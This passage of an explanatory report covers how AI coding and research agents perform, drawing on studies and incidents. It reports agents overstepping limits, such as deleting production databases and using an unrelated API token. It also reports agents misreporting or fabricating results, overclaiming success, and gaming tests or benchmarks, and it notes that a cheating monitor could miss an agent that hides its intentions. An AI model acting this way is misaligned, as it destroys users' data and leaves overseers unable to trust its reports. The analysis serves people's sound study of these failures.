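These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also varied the instructions given to the same model. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so for nearly every task and solved 359 of the 500, the same number as without the request, though 27 of the solved tasks were different. When they asked Kimi K2 Thinking not to write any, it solved 13 fewer tasks but read about half as many tokens. Two other models, one asked to write tests and the other asked not to, each solved slightly fewer tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

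This doesn't show that the tests are useless. Each instruction had only one run per task, and the data are compatible with Kimi losing as much as six percentage points. The agents could also run the projects' existing tests. A new program such as Rajasekaran's game maker has none, so the agent's own tests may matter more there.

The content of the test files helps explain the small effect. Opus 4.5 wrote an average of about 20 lines per task that displayed a value and only five that checked whether a value was right. The agents seem to have used many of their "tests" to see what the program was doing. That can help an agent find a bug, but a report that these files ran without an error is very weak evidence that the program is correct.

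When agents do write a test, they often get the expected answer wrong. *REAgent* (2026) counted a test as correct if it reproduced the original bug, passed once the project's real fix was applied, and left working features unaffected. Only 13% of the tests a model wrote without further guidance were correct. The paper's method raised this to between 23% and 46%. The improved tests helped agents repair more bugs even though most were still wrong, so a test can apparently help find a fix without being reliable enough to approve it.

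### When the code and the tests share a mistake

The guesthouse worker selected bookings by arrival date and then wrote tests that did the same. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this kind of repetition reduces fault detection. They collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them both in the conversation that contained the faulty code and in a new conversation that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

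Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected about 25%. The description-only tests did better for all five models. The gap remained when the model was asked to reason step by step or verify its tests, and when it wrote more tests. In a related comparison, giving a model the task description along with the code raised detection by only about two percentage points over giving it the code alone. The model appears to have based the tests' expected results mainly on the code.

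A test can miss a fault by never trying the right input, so 86% isn't necessarily the share of cases in which code and tests shared a misreading. The 11-point difference is a better estimate of the harm done by seeing the faulty code first. The researchers kept only faults that were fairly hard to detect and used small or older models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A stronger model would probably do better on both measures.

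In the forty-task project from the first section, tests that catch 14% of the errors and lead to repairs would raise the chance of a flawless result only from 45% to 50%. Tests written from the outline would raise it to 55%. Starting with a fresh context window is worth doing because it takes little effort, but here it still left three-quarters of the faults in place.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) supplied a written specification and inputs known to trigger the faults, but the generated tests still detected at most about 30% of them. Since the right inputs were already chosen, much of the remaining difficulty must lie in knowing what output the program should produce. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) finds that a person is still needed to write a correct specification, and warns that people easily mistake passing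 tests for proof that the code is correct.

### Tests that reject correct work

A test can also fail a program that meets every requirement in the outline. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, both for this reason and because models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers checked each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults in their tests or description.

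The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so an agent could solve the problem correctly and still fail by choosing a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests required fixes for three bugs when the description mentioned only one.

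The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found difficult, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. If no agent could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which would leave room for only about 3 percentage points of improvement.

Some models had information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the description did not give. The model recalled the name in its reasoning from the software's later release notes, so passing those tests depended more on memory than on skill.

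METR's maintainers had looked at 31 changes that failed the tests and found that the tests had rejected good work in only one of 27 problems. But METR's sample was small and came from three projects, while OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed. OpenAI also counted tests that could reject a correct solution, whether or not an agent had submitted one.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February but withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 tasks, and a separate group of engineers, with five people reviewing each task, judged 249 to be faulty. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, concludes that 15% to 24% of the tasks cannot be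 solved from the information given.

Some of the broken tasks were too lenient rather than too strict. The engineers thought 9.4% of the benchmark had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. This may partly explain why the best models scored 80.3%, which would be impossible if every broken task rejected every agent. Some agents had also copied the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, which fits the high gaming rates Luo and colleagues found on it.

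An overly strict test puts an agent in much the same position as *ImpossibleBench* does. The honest response is to solve the problem as described and report that the test seems wrong. A benchmark with such a test scores that response as a failure, while an agent that finds the required name in the project's history passes. A company that trains or chooses models by these scores may be rewarding the behaviour it wants to avoid. The same can happen in an ordinary project if the harness keeps sending a worker back until a faulty test passes.

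### What a pass establishes under each kind of test

How strongly a passed test indicates correct work depends on who wrote the test, what they had seen when they wrote it, and what the agent doing the work could see or change.

| Kind of test | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the worker after the code | The code does what the worker expected in the cases it tried | The worker's reading of the outline. If the file only displays values, even the listed cases |
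| Written by another agent from the outline alone | The code agrees with a second reading of the outline | Anything that both readings got wrong, and cases the tests leave out |
| Given to the worker, which can edit them | Very little until someone compares the tests with the originals | The tests as well as the code |
| Given to the worker, which can only read them | The code gives the expected answers in the listed cases | The code may handle only those cases |
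| Held-out | The code gives the expected answers in cases the worker could not prepare for, if they really stayed hidden | Untested behaviour, code quality and the expected answers themselves |

Even a read-only check can accept an empty stand-in if it doesn't test what the code does, as the compiler did during the Bun port. Held-out tests prevent most of this, but evaluators need to check that agents can't get at the tests or the solution. Agents in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests, and agents on SWE-Bench Pro found the solution, so they didn't need to see the tests. Cursor's SQLite experiment guarded against both problems, so its passes are stronger evidence that the code is correct.

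A failed test needs to be interpreted as carefully as a passed one, because it shows only that the code and the test are inconsistent. In these audits, the test was often wrong. If an agent may report the inconsistency instead of having to make the test pass, a person can review the case and decide which is right.

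## Research projects delegated to agents

The tasks in the last section had tests, though the tests were sometimes wrong. Many research questions have no tests at all. If an agent writes a paper about how a language model's personality works, no program can check whether the paper is any good.

In two studies from the summer of 2026, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research projects. In one, they had to answer an open question, and experts rejected both of their papers. In the other, they had to improve a score, and their best methods scored higher than experienced researchers' ideas.

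### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work. Two cases can show how such a project fails, but they are too few to show how often it does.

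The first question was whether a model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights, the internal numbers set during training. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. Suppose such a model predicts which of the guesthouse's guests will cancel. The alarm should stay silent if more families start booking and cancel about as often as predicted, but it should go off if guests start to cancel for new reasons, even though nobody knows yet who will cancel.

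Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, separate credit for the processors that run experiments, its own computer and internet access. It was told to write a paper worthy of a top conference, to explore for 48 hours before writing unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough, and to get reviews from several AI tools. The instructions contained no hints about which approach might work.

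Apart from tasks such as setting up accounts, people stepped in three times. They repaired a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by 24 hours (included in the six days) and asked for a rewrite because the drafts were unreadable. The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis's team had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

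The papers' authors scored the results on the conference's own scales.

| Criterion | Personality traits | Accuracy alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6, "Reject" | 1 of 6, "Strong Reject" |

Some failures were in execution. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread. A person could fix that in an afternoon, but the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgement.

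### Why the authors rejected the papers

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to its choice of method. The agent had apparently picked its five traits by hand, including formality and cheerfulness, and its results did not extend to a larger set of ten traits. The agent also trained the model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. It missed the possibility that a model trained on cheerful text would write "wonderful" more often even if nothing else about the model had changed.

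Africa did find it interesting that training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make the model behave harmfully in general, although earlier research suggested it would. But he also suspected that the agent could not produce harmful behaviour because it used small training sets, so even this finding may come from a weak experiment.

The accuracy-alarm paper overstated its conclusion. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat general-purpose methods, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He added that in his experience those signals don't work either. So the agent's measurements were probably right, and a test that checked only the measurements would have passed the paper.

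The agent then proposed its own general-purpose alarm, which Nguyen considered close to existing methods. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Both agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' first approaches but dropped them after small tests. If a new method beats the old one in 60% of comparisons on average, there is still a 37% chance that it will win five or fewer out of ten and look useless. With 100 comparisons, the chance of winning half or fewer is under 3%. The agents could have afforded larger trials, since one spent about a third of its model budget and the other about two-fifths, or roughly $1,000 to $1,250 each.

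They also stopped exploring early. The personality agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours on three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again.

### Reviews that the agents did not use well

Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also relied too heavily on the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools.

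Rajasekaran's evaluator, which had explicit criteria even for matters of taste, could report faults that made clear what the worker had to repair, such as a broken rectangle tool. But to fix "the traits look hand-picked", the agent would have had to choose new traits for a good reason and repeat most of its experiments. The reviews also listed serious faults next to trivial ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

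Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good these AI reviews are. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

### A second model and the study's limits

To find out whether the model or the harness had caused the problems, Kirgis's team repeated the accuracy-alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This model also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, although it found and used a real dataset. It managed its budget badly too, but in the opposite way from the first model: it went through the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

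The reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and it discloses this. I don't think either of these changes the verdict on the papers, because the agents' own reviewers raised similar objections. The reason for the papers' weaknesses is less certain. Kirgis's team blames a lack of creativity and judgement, while some co-authors think the agents got stuck on their first conclusions.

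The experiment also required agents to write a paper even if they had nothing to report. It didn't test a person on the same question with the same six-day limit. The original authors had taken months, so the comparison shows that the agents fell short of good finished research, but not that a person would have done better in the same time.

### Ten alignment failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents at Anthropic the narrower job of using training to correct ten alignment failures in small models, one at a time. An alignment failure is behavior that goes against what a model's makers want, such as deceiving users or agreeing with whatever they say.

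Public benchmarks already existed for all ten. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same steps:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any result.
3. Submit the code to a monitoring agent, which rejects methods that break the rules, for example by training on benchmark questions.
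4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes.
5. Send the trained model to a separate evaluator and post the score for the others to see.

The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases before training and 85% after, the method closed 45 points of the 60-point gap to full honesty, or 75%. The agents optimised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks averages 63% but has a geometric mean of 43%. A method that brings no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

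The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. An agent could raise this score without improving the model's behavior, so the researchers added further checks.

| Check | What it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | Methods that suit only the benchmarks they optimised | Better than the untrained model on all ten failures |
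| Simulated conversations with Petri, an auditing tool | Gains that disappear outside the benchmarks | Better in almost every comparison |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | Methods that suit only one small model | The gains held |
| Tests of maths, general knowledge and following instructions | Good behaviour gained by making the model less capable | The evaluator disqualified methods that clearly lowered a score |

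The unseen benchmark was not completely independent, because the researchers used it to choose which of the leading methods to test on Petri and the larger models. They treat Petri as the real test, since they did not use its results to select anything. Beating an untrained model is a fairly low bar, although doing so on all ten failures is hard to explain by luck.

The agents mostly refined known ideas. For the tendency to agree with users, 98% of the methods used one published technique. Refining known ideas was enough here because each attempt took half an hour and produced a numerical result. The agents in the Kirgis study had no similar way to tell whether a new direction was better than the old one.

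### Why the human comparison is not direct

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability tests.

The researchers nevertheless decline to call this a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random noise typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high.

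The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. Compared with the best human proposal, Anthropic puts the agents' lead at 20%. The comparison also used the benchmarks that the agents had optimised for, not the unseen one.

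An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The processors cost extra. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results.

Agents scored about the same in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 that didn't. People's main contribution was therefore deciding which failures to study, how to measure them and what counted as cheating.

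A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning, so it might miss an agent that hid its intentions.

The first version of the paper, on Anthropic's research blog, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better because a new or rare failure has no benchmark to optimise.

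*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how agents working on such problems could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends any harm. Reviewers saw the faults in the two papers in the Kirgis study, but those reviewers had already worked on the questions for months, which someone who delegates a new question has not done.

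### How often OpenAI's researchers step in

Most research at an AI company probably lies between these two projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much help agents need with it. In the six months before it appeared on 6 September, OpenAI's researchers stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The figure applies only to successful tasks, so it doesn't give the success rate. OpenAI also doesn't explain how much each intervention contributed, so correcting a file name and rescuing the whole project would both count. An agent did the classifying, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably excludes many open-ended tasks, because their success is hardest to establish.

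In the same article, OpenAI announces that it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The two statements are compatible, because interns are expected to need supervision. Success rates rose between January and July, but very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

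### Claims that do not match the work

When no test can settle whether a result is good, the person depends more on the agent's own account of it. In the Kirgis study, the agents' accounts were fairly honest. The team found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and Nguyen praised their frankness about limitations. Subagents misreported or invented results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught all five.

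*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that found many more problems. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and listed the conditions that each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met every condition. An AI judge failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because the papers claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records.

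GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents, including one running on Opus 4.8, never passed. Lee and colleagues failed a paper if it broke any one of a list of conditions, whereas the Kirgis study looked for deception in two papers, so the results don't contradict each other. GPT-6 Astra, the model that came first, was also the judge.

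*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. The second model ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers as the first judge. The figure of 114 therefore depends heavily on the judge, although favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking.

They also checked 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported ones were real numbers from the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, measurement or run. In the guesthouse example, this would be like a report that gives April's total as March's. A search of the accounts would find the number and seem to confirm the report. In the study, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

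Agents can also run the right experiment and report a misleading result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, *InnovationEval*, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

Agents overstate their success in ordinary programming too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them. In 69%, the agent had overstated how well the task had gone. The sample contains only claims that users challenged, so it shows what kind of mistake is common but not how often agents make it.

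*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward an agent for appearing to finish. On easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it done go together. Hard or tedious tasks take much more effort to complete, but claiming to have completed them is just as easy.

A required check can help. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had been verified. Instructions alone were not enough, and the gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the harness required verification.

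Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that uses the words around a number to look for the run it came from. When the program confirmed a number, people agreed in 78 of 85 cases. But it could confirm only about a quarter of the numbers, and a person could trace most of the rest. Someone who wants to rely on the whole paper still has to check the unconfirmed numbers by hand.

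## Agents that deleted data while carrying out a task

The rejected papers in the last section did no harm because readers could ignore them, but an agent working on a live system can do damage that rejecting its work won't undo. Three accidents between July 2025 and April 2026 show how this happens. Two are well documented because the customers described them in public and the companies hosting their databases responded. The third, at Amazon, is less certain because the company disputes what anonymous employees told a newspaper.

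### Replit and the shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from a plain-language description. After nine days, the agent deleted the application's production database, which held the live data. The database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

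Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. But the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce it. The agent could write to the live data because the development and live versions of the program used the same database, which Lemkin hadn't known.

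The agent said it had run `npm run db:push`, according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Commands of this kind change a database's structure to match the one written in the code, and Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* explains that they are meant for development. If the guesthouse's code renamed the table `guests` to `visitors`, the command might delete `guests` and create an empty `visitors` table, erasing the guest list. It is unclear whether Lemkin's data was lost this way.

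When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had acted without permission, had "panicked" at empty query results, and had destroyed months of work. This is weak evidence of what happened, because a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in answer to a question. Lemkin had been building the application for only nine days. If the queries came back empty before the command ran, either the data was already gone or the queries were faulty. The database's logs would be better evidence of the order of events.

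The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) says that he tried anyway and reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent may simply have been wrong. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that the documentation described rollbacks that include database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge a claim that data cannot be restored, according to *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

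Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. He announced separate databases for development and production, an easier restore process, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can no longer modify the production database that Replit manages. Changes to that database's structure reach the live data only when the user publishes a new version and approves the changes. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

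### PocketOS and a token with too much power

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. Jer Crane, the founder, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

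1. The agent found that two sets of login details did not match. It decided to solve this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
2. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets a program send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
3. It used the token to send Railway a single command to delete the volume.
4. Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database.

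The deletion took nine seconds. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could also delete storage.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Its instructions were never to guess and never to run destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The purpose of the Git rule was clear enough, but its wording did not cover a command sent to a hosting company, and any list of forbidden commands will leave some out.

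On Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with him by Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of that contact, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

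Crane blames Cursor for an agent that ignored its rules, and Railway for tokens that give access to everything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. PocketOS had used a token that covered the whole account. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

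Abdelwahab answers only part of Crane's complaint. The limits he lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do. A token limited to staging would have protected the live database. But PocketOS needed a token that could change web addresses. If those addresses belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete its storage.

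Crane and Abdelwahab also disagreed about backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps additional disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway has since begun delaying deletions sent by a program by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

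### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In mid-December 2025, some Amazon customers in mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows their spending on Amazon's cloud services. The Financial Times later reported, citing people familiar with the incident, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes. According to the summary in CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Kiro then decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. The interruption reportedly lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*.

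Amazon blames user error. It says someone had set up a role (a set of permissions) incorrectly, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected its cloud business.

Both explanations could be true, since the agent may have decided on a deletion that bad permissions made possible. An engineer with the same access might never have considered deleting a live environment to make a change. Amazon's statement doesn't describe the task or Kiro's actions, so outsiders can't judge how much the agent contributed. No public record shows what the agent reported afterwards. No account mentions lost customer data.

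Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production systems, a broader change than correcting one role. A spokesperson told TechRadar (*Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*) that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but users can configure which actions it may take.

### Why a test afterwards comes too late

Self-testing works well for mistakes like the misplaced comma in the guesthouse's file, because the faulty code does no harm before the test runs. But if an agent deletes data, the data is already gone when the test runs, and the agent can't restore it by editing code.

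Tests may pass even when data has been lost. Many begin by emptying a database and loading made-up records. If the guesthouse worker runs such a test on the live database by mistake, it will delete every real booking, load three invented ones, export them, and pass because it finds a header and three correct rows. The Register reports that Lemkin found a similar danger after the accident, when he learned that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database.

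A reviewer agent that reads only the proposed code would also miss this kind of action. The PocketOS agent sent its command directly to Railway, so the command would not have appeared in a pull request. The Bun agents that discarded each other's uncommitted work also used commands, and did so before any reviewer could see the result.

Even very rare mistakes matter when a company runs many agents. Suppose one session in 10,000 includes a destructive command, and a company runs 25,000 sessions a year. The chance that at least one such command runs during the year is about 92% (1 − 0.9999^25,000). A check that stops 90% of these commands before they run lowers that chance to about 22%, while a test that detects every deletion afterwards leaves it unchanged. The one-in-10,000 rate is invented, but the timing of the check matters in the same way whatever the real rate is.

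Testing a change on a copy first can help. Replit now lets users try a database change on a temporary copy of the production system and warns them if the change could remove data. Such a test would reveal the missing guest list in the renamed table before any guest was affected. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose agent wasn't preparing a change to the live database when it ran a command that accidentally reached it.

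### What would have stopped each accident

The table shows whether each of four ordinary safeguards, all older than AI agents, would have prevented the deletion. For Kiro, this assumes the newspaper's account is right.

| Safeguard | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test environment | Yes. The command would have changed only test data | No. PocketOS had one, but the token also worked outside it | Unclear, since the engineers may have wanted a change to the live system |
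| Narrow credentials | Yes, if the live data had been in its own database | Yes, if the token had worked only in staging or only for web addresses | Yes, if they had excluded deletion |
| Enforced approval for irreversible steps | Yes, if Lemkin had seen what the command would do | Probably, if the request had named the live database | Probably, if the reviewer had noticed the deletion |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | No, but a rollback recovered the data | No, but Railway recovered the data two days later | No. They would at most have made it easier to restore the service |

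The first two safeguards depend on each other. Replit's agent needed to change the database to do its job, so Replit could not simply have removed its access while development and live data were kept together. PocketOS had separated the two, but a token that worked everywhere made the separation useless.

Whether a person approves a deletion also depends on how the request describes it. The PocketOS agent assumed it was deleting something in staging. If it had asked Crane, "May I delete the unused staging volume?", he might well have agreed. A request based on Railway's records could have shown him that the volume held the live database. Crane proposes that a service require confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a reply to an email or text message.

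If agents asked about every command, people would click through without reading, as Anthropic described happening with routine approvals. It makes more sense for agents to ask only before steps that nobody can undo, and to reduce the number of such steps. Railway's 48-hour delay reduces them by giving the customer time to reverse a deletion. But the delay helps only if someone notices in time, and a similar delay would be less practical for payments or urgent emails.

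Backups eventually helped both Lemkin and Crane, but both believed for a while that they had lost data permanently. The agent told Lemkin this, and Crane concluded it from Railway's documentation and what he could see in his account. A practice restore beforehand would have shown them what they could recover and how long it would take, though it might not have revealed Railway's disaster backups, which customers don't manage themselves.

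The table omits written instructions because they don't prevent an agent from acting. Lemkin says he gave his instructions eleven times in capital letters. Crane had chosen what he considered the best available model and given it explicit safety rules. He concluded that the limits have to be in the services and tokens. Better models may follow instructions more often, but a company can't assume they always will.

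## How much review agent work gets in practice

Nobody read the commands that damaged the Replit and PocketOS databases before they ran. People have more time to review most of what agents produce, because it arrives as proposed code changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often anyone reviewed such changes at one company over 28 months.

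The company sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly told several hundred engineering staff to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Over roughly the same period, the share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%.

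### How the study separated AI from everything else

The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, and logs showing when each developer used Cursor or Claude Code. Early users opened more pull requests than their colleagues even before they had the tools, so simply comparing users with non-users would have mixed this existing difference with any effect of AI.

He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after their first month with an AI tool, then compared that change with the change among coworkers who weren't using one. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while coworkers without it go from 20 to 22. Her output rose by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of about 1.36 (1.5 / 1.1).

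The main estimate is a factor of 1.46 at the usage level of April 2026. It is lower than 2.09 because it leaves out changes that affected the whole company. The gain began with a jump of about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and reached a factor of two only after about nine months. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

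The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The researchers call the gain in output they measured an upper envelope, meaning that most companies should expect a smaller one. This company was young and keen on AI, and it set no limit on spending for the tools. Claude Code alone cost $42 per developer in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026. The company also had a lot of new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but only by 12% in older ones, which could be chance. The study can't show whether other companies keep more or less of their human review.

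### Three times as many changes for reviewers

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The counts in the table are approximate because they were calculated by applying the reported percentages to every 100 pull requests the company used to have.

| What people did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
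|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one review comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. AI reviewers covered much of what people didn't, and the share of pull requests they looked at rose from about 19% before the change to 84% at the end.

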